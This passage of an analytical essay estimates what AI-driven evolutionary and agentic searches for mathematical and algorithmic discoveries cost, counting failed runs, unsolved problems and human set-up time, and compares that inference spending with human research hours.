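The FunSearch run needed about ten evaluator-hours for every GPU-hour. But an evaluator-hour on a CPU costs much less than a GPU-hour, so the spending was split less unevenly.

*FunL2O* (2026), a search for better inputs to systems that learn to solve optimisation problems, reports both the cost of language-model use and the computing time spent on testing. The search evaluated 48 programs at about $4 of language-model use each, or $192 in total. Testing them required retraining a model for each program, which took 12 GPU-hours altogether, and running the results, which took 13.3 CPU-hours. At $2 to $3 per GPU-hour, the GPU time would add $24 to $36, or 13% to 19%, to the language-model cost.

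In other systems, the evaluator can cost more than the model. *AlphaLab* (2026) describes a system of agents that plan and run optimisation experiments. On one task, its model use cost $120 to $200. A campaign also occupied four H100 GPUs for 12 to 48 hours, which would cost another $100 to $600 at cloud rates.

The game-playing study shows why evaluator time is hard to reconstruct. Li and colleagues aimed for 25 to 30 minutes per round of evaluation on a four-core worker. If each of the 6,400 programs took one full round, the total would be 10,700 to 12,800 core-hours. But simple games finish much faster, and the general methods had to play many games, so the actual total could be well below or above this range.

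Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible for AlphaEvolve to spend around 100 compute-hours evaluating one program. A thousand such evaluations would take 100,000 compute-hours. If these were GPU-hours at $2 to $3 each, they would cost $200,000 to $300,000, and the cost of model use would be small by comparison. Running the evaluations in parallel shortens the wait without reducing the total compute-hours. Dropping weak programs after a small test lowers the total, so the estimate should multiply the number of programs by the average compute-hours per program, not the maximum.

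Another reason to keep evaluator computation separate from T is that people working on the same problem would also run code, sometimes a lot of it. Counting this computation only for the search would make the search look worse than it is.

### Tokens, dollars or FLOP

Tokens are the easiest unit to verify because they come straight from the logs, and a price cut does not change them. But a token from a large model takes far more computation than one from a small model. Models also divide text into tokens differently, and some write much longer answers than others. In AlphaLab's runs on one task, ranking the models by tokens gives a different order from ranking them by cost:

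| Model | Input tokens | Output tokens | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.3 million | 1.0 million | about $150 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 116.9 million | 1.5 million | about $200 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 195.3 million | 3.4 million | about $120 |

Sonnet used the most tokens but cost the least. Differences in cost can be much greater with small models. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026), a study of how models make decisions, gave several models nearly the same number of calls. Claude Haiku 4.5 used 1.30 million tokens and cost $2.72, while Mistral-7B used 0.96 million and cost $0.03.

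Counting in dollars makes it possible to add up the use of different models and include the evaluator, but the same tokens can have very different prices. At gpt-5-mini's rates, the tokens of the game-playing run would cost $1,175 instead of $5,400. At the GPT-5.4 rates in *Budget-Aware LLM Discovery via Cost-Calibrated Frontier Utility*, $2.50 and $15.00 per million, they would cost $9,000. These figures show only the effect of the price list, because a different model would not have used the same number of tokens or found the same programs. In that study, an ordinary call cost about 1 cent with GLM-5 and 10 cents with GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4's token prices are at most eight times GLM-5's, so it probably also used more tokens per call.

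Caching can also cut the cost of a run several-fold without changing the token count. For the three models that Peng and colleagues used, cached input was between 5 and 50 times cheaper than fresh input. On the cheapest model, reading 100 million tokens would cost $15 fresh and 30 cents cached. Caching matters most for agents that keep long conversations, since each request includes the earlier text again. AlphaLab's Opus run seems to be an example. At that model's June 2026 prices of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, the run would cost about $620 without caching, about three times the reported $200.

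Prices also change, so *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery* (2025), which reimplemented FunSearch, set its budgets in a unit called relative tokens and gave the dollar cost only for reference. A run of 100 million relative tokens with Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $25 in February 2025. A conversion factor in dollars therefore needs a date. If prices halve, K in dollars halves too, even if the search has not improved.

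A FLOP count measures computation, so it does not change with prices, and it accounts for model size. For the FunSearch run, the estimate of 900 million tokens gives 2.7 × 10^19 FLOP, and the GPU limit gives 8.1 × 10^20. Calculating a figure for the game-playing run would require the number of parameters that Gemini 3.5 Flash uses per token, which Google does not appear to have published. The simple formula also leaves out the extra computation that long prompts require. It treats input and output alike, although a model can process a prompt in parallel but has to generate its answer one token at a time, which uses the hardware less efficiently. Models also improve, so a 2026 model may write better programs than a 2023 model with the same number of FLOP.

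Tokens are the best unit for the record, provided that the record separates token types and names the model, because dollars can be calculated from them later at any price. Dollars are the better unit for K when judging whether a search is cheaper than a researcher. FLOP are mainly useful for comparing open models over several years. For the game-playing run, a sufficient entry would be "Gemini 3.5 Flash, 300 million input and 550 million output tokens including reasoning, $1.50 and $9.00 per million, no caching discount", with the evaluator's core-hours on a separate line.

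## Charging for failed runs and failed problems

Most runs of an evolutionary search on a hard problem fail, and the cost of a discovery has to include the failed runs. FunSearch reached its cap set of 512 vectors in 4 of 140 runs. That is one success per 35 runs on average, which would cost about $28,000 to $49,000 if each run cost $800 to $1,400. Runs on problems that the search never solves also add to the cost, but published accounts often leave them out.

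### From one run to one discovery

Suppose every run on a problem costs c and succeeds with probability s, independently of the other runs. Let E be the expected cost of repeating the search until it succeeds. The first run costs c whatever happens. With probability 1 − s it fails, and the user is back at the start with an expected cost of E still to come. So

E = c + (1 − s) × E, which gives E = c / s.

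This is the T / s in the formula for K, with c in tokens or dollars.

The c in this formula has to be the average over all runs. Many searches stop when they reach their target, so a successful run often costs less than a failed one. If a success costs c₁ and a failure costs c₀, then

E = c₁ + c₀ × (1 − s) / s,

because on average (1 − s) / s failures come before the first success. Dividing the cost of a successful run by s would price the failures too low.

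The number of runs needed for a discovery can be far from the average. If each run has a success rate of s, the chance that N runs all fail is (1 − s)^N. At a success rate of 1 in 35, a budget of 35 runs yields no discovery 36% of the time. A 95% chance of at least one success takes 104 runs, about three times the average.

### FunSearch's success rates

Romera-Paredes and colleagues repeated several of their searches to see how often each one worked. The last column below assumes every run cost $800 to $1,400.

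| Result counted as a success | Successful runs | 95% interval for the success rate | Runs per success | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap set of 512 vectors, n = 8 | 4 of 140 | 0.8–7.2% | 35 | $28,000–49,000 |
| Full symmetric admissible set I(15,10) | 2 of 5 | 5–85% | 2.5 | $2,000–3,500 |
| Full admissible set I(12,7) | 3 of 5 | 15–95% | 1.7 | $1,300–2,300 |
| Any admissible set that improved the bound on cap set growth | 15 of 15 | 78–100% | 1 | $800–1,400 |

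In I(15,10), the first number is the length of the vectors and the second is the number of nonzero entries in each. The last row covers the ten runs on I(12,7) and I(15,10) and five more on a larger set. All 15 improved the record lower bound on how fast the largest cap sets grow with n. Those ten runs therefore have a success rate of 50% if only full sets count and 100% if any improved bound counts.

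The assumption about cost matters most for the cap set, because the $800 to $1,400 estimate is for an admissible-set run. A cap-set run may have needed more or fewer programs, and its programs took a different amount of time to test. If a cap-set run cost half as much, the discovery would cost $14,000 to $25,000. At roughly 900 million tokens per run, a discovery would take about 32 billion tokens, but this figure also depends on the uncertain length of a run.

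Four successes in 140 runs are also too few to estimate the rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval is 0.8% to 7.2%, which corresponds to between 14 and 128 runs per success, or $11,000 to $179,000 per success when combined with the range of run costs. The two rates based on five runs are even less certain. Two successes in five runs are compatible with needing anywhere from just over one run per success to 19.

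All 140 runs would have cost $112,000 to $196,000 at the same prices. Charging that whole sum to one discovery would overstate its cost, since a team that only wanted the cap set would have stopped at the first success. The later runs measured how reliable the search was.

### Problems that never yielded

The formula c / s works for a problem that the search can solve. If s is zero, no number of repetitions helps, and the user usually can't tell this in advance. For a set of problems, the cost per discovery is

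E = (C₁ + C₂ + … + C_M + P) / D.

Here C_i is the cost of all runs on problem i until the first success or until the team gave up, P is the cost of pilot runs and tuning, and D is the number of problems that yielded a discovery. The total already includes the failed runs, so dividing it by s would count them twice. AlphaEvolve improved the record on about one problem in five, so if spending were equal across problems, each improvement would cost about five times as much as the work on one problem.

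Inference used on failed problems belongs in the total unless people can tell beforehand which problems are solvable, because without that knowledge the search has to try the others to find the ones that work. Failures can also be useful, for example by exposing a badly stated problem, but inference per discovery doesn't measure that benefit. People fail at problems too, so H has to include their failures if the search's total includes its own.

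Published cases rarely include the figures needed for this calculation. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, says most public evidence on AI and research mathematics has severe reporting bias, because people announce successes and not failures. They often don't disclose the number of attempts, the computation used or the amount of human help. If a company tries 100 problems and publishes only the one it solved, its success rate appears to be 100%.

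A stated price can leave out a lot even when the number of problems is public, as a Google DeepMind project shows. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, a system that applies evolutionary search to proofs. It stores unfinished proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Partial proofs have no natural score, so a cheaper model compares and ranks them. The team ran the system on 353 statements of open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a limit of 3,000 episodes (extended work sessions by the model) on each. It solved nine, at a stated cost of a few hundred dollars per problem.

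That cost covers successful proofs only. If every search had cost $300 (an illustrative figure), the whole project would have cost about $106,000, or $11,800 per solved statement. The real figure is probably higher, because the failed searches ran to the limit and the successful ones stopped early. Nine is also a generous count of successes, because the nine statements belong to seven problems, and Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, judged only four of those unambiguously resolved. At $300 per search, the cost per unambiguously resolved problem would be about $26,500.

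Tsoukalas and colleagues later ran a simpler agent, without evolution, on the nine solved statements. It solved all nine, although the hardest cost more. Because this test covered only problems already known to be solvable, it doesn't show how many of the 353 the simpler agent would have solved, or what it would have spent on the rest.

### Pilot runs and tuning

The cost of a discovery should include the pilot runs that led to it, as FunSearch's work on admissible sets shows. FunSearch could not find a full I(15,10) set when it searched all possible sets. It did find full I(12,7) sets, and the researchers noticed that these were symmetric. They then restricted the search to symmetric sets, and it found a full I(15,10) set in two of five runs. A team starting from nothing would need about 1.7 runs to find a full I(12,7) set and another 2.5 for I(15,10), or 4.2 in all. At the same price per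 run, including the I(12,7) runs raises the cost from $2,000–3,500 to about $3,300–5,800, not counting the failed unrestricted attempts.

Finding the right settings can take more runs than the final search. Romera-Paredes and colleagues tested I(15,10) with the full FunSearch system, with four versions that each lacked one component, and with StarCoder in place of Codey. Each set-up got five runs. The full system succeeded twice, the version with only one program in each prompt succeeded once, and the other four set-ups never succeeded. Across all 30 runs there were three successes, or one per ten runs, compared with one per 2.5 runs for the full system alone. These were deliberate tests of the method that nobody needs to repeat to use FunSearch, but a team that had to find the right set-up by trial would have to do something similar.

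The figure of a few dollars that Georgiev and colleagues gave for beating the bound on an autocorrelation inequality has the same limitation. It is the cost of the cheapest strategy they found, many runs with a small model. They had studied the problem with 170 experiments on the number of parallel processes, and had compared 50 experiments with a cheap model to 20 with an expensive one. Anyone who uses their strategy now can expect a low bill, but Georgiev and colleagues did not know the strategy when they began.

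They also report that they got better at writing prompts with practice, and that asking for search procedures instead of direct constructions gave much better results. Early runs with worse prompts helped tune the later ones. If those early runs benefit 67 problems, each problem should be assigned only a share of them. The simplest way to do this is to add up everything the project used and divide once, at the end.

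Choosing the best model afterwards has a similar effect. Tao describes a test called First Proof, in which four AI systems attempted ten unpublished research problems. Seven problems received a passing solution from at least one system. A user would have to pay to run all four systems to get that success rate.

### A portfolio with a stated budget

FrontierMath Erdős, a test from the research organisation Epoch AI, allows a fuller account. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open in August 2026, looking for ones whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. The list was fixed before the test, and each model had one attempt per conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours of working time.

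Here, an agent works on one proof at a time, with a command line, a text editor, mathematical software and an offline collection of papers. It can delegate to subagents, but this isn't evolutionary search because there is no population of scored programs from which to build the next prompt. A separate checker only accepts or rejects the finished Lean proof. The results therefore can't be used to set T or s for a system like AlphaEvolve, but they show how counting every failure changes the cost.

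Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, one for $218 and the other for $247. The other 66 attempts reached the limit. The cost per solution was

(218 + 247 + 66 × 300) / 2 = about $10,100,

which agrees with their own estimate of roughly $10,000. The phrase "cost per problem" could refer to three very different numbers here. The average was $232 per successful attempt, $298 per problem tried and $10,100 per problem solved.

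The $300 limit also understates what the attempts used. OpenAI had not yet published GPT-6 Astra's prices, so the test software applied another model's prices, which were about half as high. The attempts that reached the limit had used $545 to $572 each. One of the 66 solved a third conjecture for $405, but Adamczewski and Bloom did not count it because it exceeded $300. On these figures, actual spending was about $36,000 to $38,000, or $12,000 to $13,000 per solution with the third included. A model that knew its true budget might also have paced its work differently.

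The four other models solved nothing, and Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that all their attempts ran out of budget. At $300 each, those 272 attempts would have cost about $82,000. A user who didn't know which model to choose and tried all five would have spent around $102,000 on two solutions, or $51,000 per solution.

Epoch AI then made more attempts with GPT-6 Astra, some with larger budgets or different agent settings. Across all attempts, the model solved five of the 68 conjectures at a cost of over $220,000, or more than $44,000 per solved conjecture. It solved some conjectures more than once, so 14 attempts succeeded. Those 14 cost about $4,600 together, or 2% of the total, and the rest of the spending went to failed attempts.

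Repeated attempts showed that some conjectures were much harder for this model than others. The model solved problem 74 in all six attempts and problem 126 in all four, always for less than $300. It solved problem 1 in two of four attempts, and problems 548 and 571 in one of three attempts each. It failed in all 172 attempts on 56 other conjectures.

An average success rate hides such differences. Suppose a run costs $1,000, and the chance of success is 50% on one problem and 1% on another. One run on each costs $2,000 and yields 0.51 discoveries on average, or about $3,900 per discovery. Repeating the runs until both problems were solved would cost $102,000 on average, or $51,000 per discovery. In the same way, the $10,100 from the benchmark run is an average over one attempt at each problem on the list. A user who spent another $10,100 on the conjectures that had just failed would probably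 get nothing.

With only two successes, the cost of solving new problems is also hard to predict. The 95% confidence interval for a success rate of 2 in 68 is about 0.4% to 10%. At $300 per attempt, a solution on another list of problems chosen in the same way could cost from about $3,000 to more than $80,000.

A problem that goes unsolved at $300 may still be solvable. According to the benchmark's page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), someone had solved 17 of the 68 by 29 October 2026. Many of those solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. The page lists outside solutions separately, and they should count toward D only if the total includes the cost of producing them.

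### How the choice of problems changes the cost

The same kind of system can cost far less per solution on an easier list of problems. *OEIS Open* (2026) reports a test of agents on 492 conjectures about integer sequences, with a spending limit of $50 per conjecture. The agents resolved up to 147 of them, and at that rate each solution cost at most 492 × $50 / 147 = $167. That is about a sixtieth of the cost on FrontierMath Erdős. The models tested included Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, neither of which solved any of Bloom's 68 conjectures.

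*h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps a model working on one Lean proof until a checker accepts it or the money runs out. With a cheap model, it solved 598 of the 672 past university competition problems in PutnamBench. The average cost was $1.08 per problem attempted, and including the cost of failures raises the average per problem solved only to $1.21. With a stronger model, the system settled eight of 236 conjectures listed as open.

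| Problems | Tried | Solved | Tried per problem solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| PutnamBench, h1 | 672 | 598 | 1.1 |
| Integer-sequence conjectures, *OEIS Open* | 492 | 147 | 3.3 |
| Open conjectures, h1 | 236 | 8 | 30 |
| FrontierMath Erdős, GPT-6 Astra | 68 | 2 | 34 |
| Erdős statements, AlphaProof Nexus | 353 | 9 | 39 |

The last column shows how many times higher the cost per solved problem is than the cost per attempted problem. The difference is negligible for competition problems, but the factor is 30 to 40 in the three tests with the lowest success rates. Those three factors are probably similar by coincidence, since the tests used different models, budgets and problems. The most relevant factor for a user comes from problems like the ones they want to solve, not from whichever problems have published figures.

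Lean's checks don't remove every error from these counts. Moalla and colleagues found several conjectures that their system could "disprove" only because the Lean statements were wrong. The Lean version of the Poincaré conjecture, for example, lacked one of its conditions.

### Signs that a cost leaves out failures

Several features of a published figure suggest that it covers only the successes:

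- The source names the problems solved but gives no list or exact number of problems tried.
- The price is for repeating a known result, as with FunSearch's $800 to $1,400.
- The token count stops when the best program appears, as in the AlphaEvolve game-playing runs, or covers only the runs that reached the target.
- The test problems are ones that some system had already solved.
- The result is the best from several models, prompts or settings, but the price is for one of them.
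- The researchers rewrote the evaluator or added a hint after a first attempt failed, and the account begins with the second attempt.
- The price is lower than the failures alone would allow. In the FrontierMath Erdős run, 66 failures at $300 and two solutions put the minimum at $9,900 per solution, so a claim of $232 could only refer to the successful attempts.

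## Estimating the human hours and forming the ratio

The human hours H are the hardest of the three terms in K to measure. Researchers can log a search's tokens and count its failed runs, but nobody records how long people would have taken to make a discovery that a machine made first. Researchers can estimate H from experts' guesses, the record of past attempts, comparisons by engineering teams, or contests in which people and a search worked on the same task.

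H should be the average time that qualified people would need to reach the same result from the same starting point, whichever source the estimate comes from. The estimate should assume they can use published papers and ordinary software, because the search could too. If an expert wrote the prompt, the comparison should be with an expert working alone, not a newcomer.

### Expert estimates

The most systematic guesses come from a second Epoch AI benchmark, *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, a collection of unsolved problems whose solutions a program can check. The mathematicians who contributed the problems guessed how long the mathematician most capable of solving each one would have to work full time to have a 50% chance of success. For the first 14 problems, the guesses ranged from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years, or from 40 to 20,000 hours at 40 hours a week and 2,000 hours a year.

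These guesses need some conversion before they can serve as H. A 50% chance gives the median time, but K needs the mean, which is higher because some attempts take very long. Suppose the chance of success is the same in every hour of work. The probability of still having no solution after t hours is then exp(−t / μ), where μ is the mean time. Setting this to one half at the median time m gives

μ = m / ln 2 ≈ 1.44 × m.

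A guess of 500 hours thus becomes about 720. The definition is also based on the single most capable mathematician, and other qualified people would presumably need longer. There is no data for calculating this second correction.

One problem in the collection, for example, asks for large hypergraphs (networks whose links can join more than two points) that avoid a certain pattern. Its contributor, Will Brian, estimated in Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs* that an expert would need 1–3 months to solve it and that 5–10 mathematicians had seriously tried. One to three months is about 170 to 500 hours, or 245 to 720 after conversion to a mean.

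Two users then obtained a solution from GPT-5.4 Pro. In later tests, GPT-5.4 solved the problem in two of four attempts. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, the limit was one million output tokens per attempt when the benchmark launched in July 2026. If the same limit applied to these tests, GPT-5.4 used at most 2 million output tokens per solution, or about 3,000 to 8,000 per research-hour. But this wasn't evolutionary search, and the figure covers only one solved problem, not the attempts on the rest of the collection.

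It also depends entirely on Brian's guess. Contributors warned Epoch AI that their time estimates were quite possibly "no better than noise". After the problem was solved, Brian said he had wondered whether the same approach might work, but it had seemed hard to work out. Someone who already had the right idea might have needed much less than three months. Brian had also rated the problem "moderately interesting", and in July 2026 Epoch AI removed it because in hindsight it fell below the benchmark's minimum for notability. Notability isn't the same as difficulty, but the removal shows that a solution can change how people see a problem.

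For this reason, it is better to ask for estimates before the search starts. Several specialists could each estimate how long it would take to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of success, which would show how uncertain they are and how much they disagree. They should also estimate the chance that the problem has a solution. Epoch AI thinks that at least 10%, and probably less than 40%, of the problems in its collection can't be solved as stated, so people could work on those for years without producing a discovery.

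### The record of past attempts

The age of a problem provides almost no information about H, because very different amounts of work can fit in the same period. AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication algorithm came 56 years after Strassen published his method in 1969. One person working full time for those 56 years would put in 112,000 hours, but 20 people who each gave the problem 50 hours would put in a total of 1,000.

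The tools also changed over that period. Novikov and colleagues list earlier attempts at such problems that used specialised numerical solvers, reinforcement learning and custom search programs. Researchers in 1969 lacked the computers that run these methods today, so H for a person working in 2025 should not include decades of waiting for hardware. Much of the work also covered many matrix sizes at once, so only part of it counts towards the 4 × 4 case. Igor Kaporin found a different algorithm with 48 multiplications in 2024. His working hours, together with those of people who tried and failed, would be a better source because they would measure H directly.

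Failed attempts can set a lower limit on H if someone has recorded their length. Suppose, as an invented example, that ten people each spent 100 hours on a problem without solving it. If the chance of success per hour is constant and the mean time to a solution is μ hours, the probability that all 1,000 hours produce nothing is exp(−1,000 / μ). This is below 5% if μ is less than about 330, so the attempts would suggest a mean of at least 330 hours for people of similar ability using similar methods. A count of people who tried, such as the 5–10 for the hypergraph problem, isn't enough for this calculation because it leaves out how long they worked.

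Later mathematics showed a short route from earlier work to FunSearch's cap set of 512 vectors. *Large caps in $\mathbb{F}_3^9$ and $\mathbb{F}_3^{11}$* (2026) starts with a seven-dimensional cap set of 236 vectors found by Calderbank and Fishburn. A construction based on reflections extends it to a nine-dimensional cap set made of three parallel layers, with 512, 80 and 512 vectors. Each of the two large layers is the same as FunSearch's cap set after a linear change of coordinates. The three layers total 1,104 vectors, more than the previous nine-dimensional record of 1,082.

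A mathematician who tried this construction before 2023 could have found the 512 vectors without FunSearch, perhaps quickly. But nobody is known to have done so, and the construction appeared almost three years after FunSearch showed that 512 was possible. The time it takes to work through the construction now would therefore be a bad estimate of the time it takes to discover it.

### Engineering comparisons

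Companies know roughly how long their engineers work on a component, so their comparisons of human time with search time should be better than guesses about open problems. Novikov and colleagues report one such comparison for a kernel, a piece of low-level code, that multiplies large matrices during the training of Google's Gemini models. The kernel splits each matrix into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the matrix and on the chip. AlphaEvolve found a rule for choosing the tiles that made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' rule did. They report that using AlphaEvolve cut the optimisation time from several months of dedicated engineering to days of automated experiments.

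If "several months" means three to six months, H is about 500 to 1,000 hours for one engineer, or 1,500 to 3,000 for a team of three. The white paper gives neither the number of engineers nor the cost of the search, so K can't be calculated. If the search cost $5,400, like the game-playing run in an earlier section, K would be $5 to $11 per hour for one engineer. That leaves out the cost of the Google chips on which AlphaEvolve timed its candidates, which could be more than the cost of the model.

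The comparison also mixes elapsed time with working time. Days of automated experiments may involve thousands of processors but very little human work, while months of engineering may include waiting for test results. The two routes also reached different results. The engineers might have needed many more months to gain another 23%, in which case the estimate of 500 to 1,000 hours is too low. AlphaEvolve's developers made the comparison themselves, so an outside team would want to see the time sheets before relying on it.

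Another Google example shows how such a comparison can give the search too much credit. AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits from the design of an arithmetic circuit in a Google chip. Novikov and colleagues mention that software used later in the design process found the same improvement independently. The change may therefore have saved close to zero human hours, even though engineers spend months refining circuits at this stage. Finding the improvement earlier still had some value.

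### Timed contests

In a contest, everyone has the same task, scorer and deadline, and the organisers record the results. The best example comes from the AtCoder Heuristic Contests, a series of programming competitions on optimisation problems such as planning delivery routes and factory schedules. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, entered its ALE-Agent in the four-hour contest of 14 December 2025. The agent finished first, ahead of 804 human participants.

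The task was to plan production with machines that make apples and machines that make other machines. Over 500 steps, a program had to choose which machines to upgrade and in what order. ALE-Agent had several language models write programs in parallel, selected the best ones, and used the results and a summary of the lessons to write the next ones. This is close to the evolutionary loop, although the company doesn't describe islands or a program database. The agent submitted its first program after two hours and immediately took the lead. It then competed closely with the eventual runner-up and regained first place about half an hour later.

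The contest cost about $1,300, including about $1,000 in model fees. The agent made 2,654 calls to GPT-5.2 and 2,119 to Gemini 3 Pro Preview, or about 21 cents per call. Sakana AI gives no token count, so K is available only in dollars. Even with a known cost and a known time limit, it depends heavily on which human hours go into the ratio:

| Comparison | Human hours | Dollars per hour |
|---|---|---|
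| One top competitor reaching the winning score | more than 4 | less than $325 |
| The whole field reaching the winning score | more than 3,216 | less than $0.40 |
| One competitor at the agent's overall rating | 4 | about $325 |

The first two rows are limits because no person reached the winning score. The strongest competitor might have reached it with another hour, while most of the 804 might never have. Adding up the whole field's time gives a very low K, but it mostly counts the hours of people who had little chance of winning. That K would be reasonable only for someone who had to recruit 804 typical participants to find one winning program.

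Both rows also leave out contests that the agent didn't win. This was its first victory. Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* reports that it came 21st among more than 1,000 people in May 2025. If the agent had, hypothetically, entered ten contests at $1,300 each and won one, the cost per win would be $13,000, and the $325 limit would rise to $3,250.

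The third row avoids this problem by using the agent's rating, which combines its results over several contests, so no contest has to count as a failure. The rating of 2592 corresponds to 66th place among active users, so the agent does in four hours roughly what the 66th-best competitor does in four hours. If a typical contest costs $1,300, K is about $325 per hour, more than three times a rate of $100 an hour. This assumes the earlier contests cost as much, which is uncertain because the company changed the agent between them. Still, it is probably the most defensible conversion factor available for a search of this kind.

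A four-hour contest can't establish the ratio for longer work. Yoichi Iwata, who oversees AtCoder's contests, notes that ALE-Agent has done best in short ones. AtCoder runs others of up to two weeks, which give people time to study a problem and try a different approach. Contest tasks also have known, workable approaches, which an open mathematical problem may lack.

For team contests, human hours are the elapsed time multiplied by the size of the team. Hash Code, a former Google competition, had teams of two to four people, so a four-hour round would represent 8 to 16 person-hours per team. *Amplifying human performance in combinatorial competitive programming* (2024) describes how a human competitor and FunSearch worked together on past Hash Code problems. This combines a person's hours with the output of a search, as does much of the published work on evolutionary search.

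### People inside the loop

Someone has to choose the problem, write the evaluator and starting program, and check the result. If people spend h hours on this for each discovery, the search has saved only H − h hours. With C for the inference per discovery, the net conversion factor is

K_net = C / (H − h).

K_net can be compared directly with an hourly wage w. The search costs C + w × h in total, while doing everything by hand costs w × H. The search is cheaper when C + w × h < w × H, which is equivalent to K_net < w. The hours h should be either subtracted from H or included in the cost of the search as w × h, but not both.

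For a set of problems, h has to include the set-up of the ones that failed. If a team spends a hours preparing each problem, tries M problems, makes D discoveries and then spends b hours checking and finishing each one,

h = a × M / D + b.

If preparation takes three hours per problem, one problem in five leads to a discovery, and checking takes ten hours, then h is 3 × 5 + 10 = 25 hours. For the 2-billion-token discovery in the first section, if H is 400 hours, subtracting h raises K only from 5.0 to 5.3 million tokens per hour. If H were 40 hours, K would rise from 50 to 133 million. If H were 20 hours, the search would take more human time than it saved. Repeated runs on the same problem don't add to the preparation time a, because they can all use the same evaluator.

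Three hours is consistent with the set-up time Georgiev and colleagues reported. They expect that preparing a conventional numerical search from scratch would usually take significantly longer. H includes that longer preparation because a person working without AlphaEvolve would have to do it.

However, the stated hours may not cover all the human input. Novikov and colleagues credit two outside mathematicians, Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao, with suggesting most of the open problems on which AlphaEvolve improved the record and advising on how to formulate them. Finding a suitable problem can take longer than writing its evaluator. If the person working by hand would receive the same problem ready-made, this time cancels out. Otherwise it should count towards h.

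The benefit of an expert's prompt is harder to measure in hours. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve tended to make the most of the advice while keeping to the original idea. An expert can write a useful paragraph in ten minutes because of years of earlier study. Those years don't belong in h, but H should then be the time this expert would need for the same problem, which may be far less than an average mathematician would need. Using a newcomer's hours for H and an expert's prompt for the search would make K too low.

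Starting code can contain a lot of human work too. *ICFP 2025*, by Akiba, a researcher at Sakana AI, describes how his team used the company's evolutionary search system, ShinkaEvolve, in a programming contest that they won. The team wrote a solution by hand, and ShinkaEvolve then made it perform significantly better. H should include the hours the team would have needed to make that improvement themselves, not the hours for the whole solution.

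Some results take much longer to check than others. A program can check a cap set of 512 vectors in a moment by going through all 130,816 pairs and confirming that the third vector needed to make a sum of zero isn't in the set. The four-dimensional Kakeya sets took much more human work. Georgiev and colleagues had a proof from Deep Think, but it used mathematics that AlphaProof could not handle, and there was no exact formula to compare with computed sizes. They had to check the proof by hand, as they did in five dimensions, and they don't report how long this took.

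For one FunSearch result, the human contribution was too large to treat as a small correction. *Using a large language model to generate program mutations* (Davis, 2024) reports that FunSearch first raised the lower bound on how fast cap sets grow with dimension from 2.2180 to 2.2184. A search restricted to symmetric sets then raised it to 2.2202. Jordan Ellenberg, a leading cap-set expert on the team, had noticed the symmetry in one of the evolved programs, so more than four fifths of the total gain came after his observation. A team member recalls in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) that they quickly found much larger sets once they restricted the search.

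Davis gives Ellenberg 99.99% of the credit for this interaction. That number is rhetorical, but subtracting hours would not divide the credit fairly either. Reading the program may have taken an afternoon, and without that reading the search might have had to run for far longer. Epoch AI had the same difficulty with several problems in its collection, and in September 2026 it added the label "human + AI" for solutions that people had reached by actively directing a model and would probably not have reached without the model. The best entry for such a case lists the tokens and the human hours side by side, with no conversion factor.

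### The cap set ratio

The eight-dimensional cap set is a cleaner case, because FunSearch found the 512 vectors itself. The skeleton that people wrote for it was about the simplest greedy algorithm possible, as Davis points out with some surprise, so h was probably small compared with the months a person might spend on the problem. The estimated cost is $28,000 to $49,000, or about 32 billion tokens, with failed runs included. There is no published estimate of H, so the ratio has to be worked out for several possible values:

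| If people would need | Dollars per research-hour | Tokens per research-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week (40 hours) | $700–1,225 | 800 million |
| 1 month (170 hours) | $165–288 | 190 million |
| 3 months (500 hours) | $56–98 | 64 million |
| 1 year (2,000 hours) | $14–25 | 16 million |

When H is unknown, it is often more useful to calculate the break-even hours, C / w + h, which is the amount of human work that would cost the same as the search. At $100 an hour, $28,000 to $49,000 buys 280 to 490 hours, or 7 to 12 weeks of full-time work by one person. FunSearch was cheaper if a mathematician would have needed longer than that. The break-even point is 560 to 980 hours at $50 an hour and 140 to 245 hours at $200 an hour.

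The uncertain success rate widens the cost range to $11,000–179,000, equivalent to 110 to 1,790 hours of a mathematician's time at $100 an hour. A mathematician who thinks the problem would take a month can't tell which route was cheaper, but one who thinks it would take two years can be fairly confident that FunSearch was cheaper.

The break-even hours for other searches vary widely:

| Search | Cost | Break-even hours at $100 an hour, without h |
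|---|---|---|
| FunSearch on a problem about permutations | about $10 | 0.1 |
| ALE-Agent in one contest | about $1,300 | 13 |
| AlphaEvolve, one game-playing run | about $5,400 | 54 |
| FunSearch, cap set of 512 vectors | $28,000–49,000 | 280–490 |

The first row comes from *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes* (2026), a mathematics paper that used FunSearch to look for pairs of permutations with a certain structure. The experiments used roughly $10 of calls to Mistral's models. If setting up the experiments took three hours, that time would cost $300, or 30 times as much as the calls. Whether a search this cheap is worthwhile therefore depends far more on the human set-up time than on the token count. The contest and game-playing rows each cover one attempt and exclude the cost of failed attempts.

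### How wide the range is

Giving a single range for the cap set requires assuming a range for H. One week to one year is reasonable. It includes the 1–3 months that Brian guessed for his hypergraph problem, and it allows for both a lucky discovery of the reflection construction and a long, unsuccessful effort. A specialist in cap sets might choose a different range.

The three uncertain quantities are then:

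- H, from 40 to 2,000 hours, a factor of 50
- the number of runs per success, from 14 to 128, a factor of 9.1
- the cost of one run, from $800 to $1,400, a factor of 1.75.

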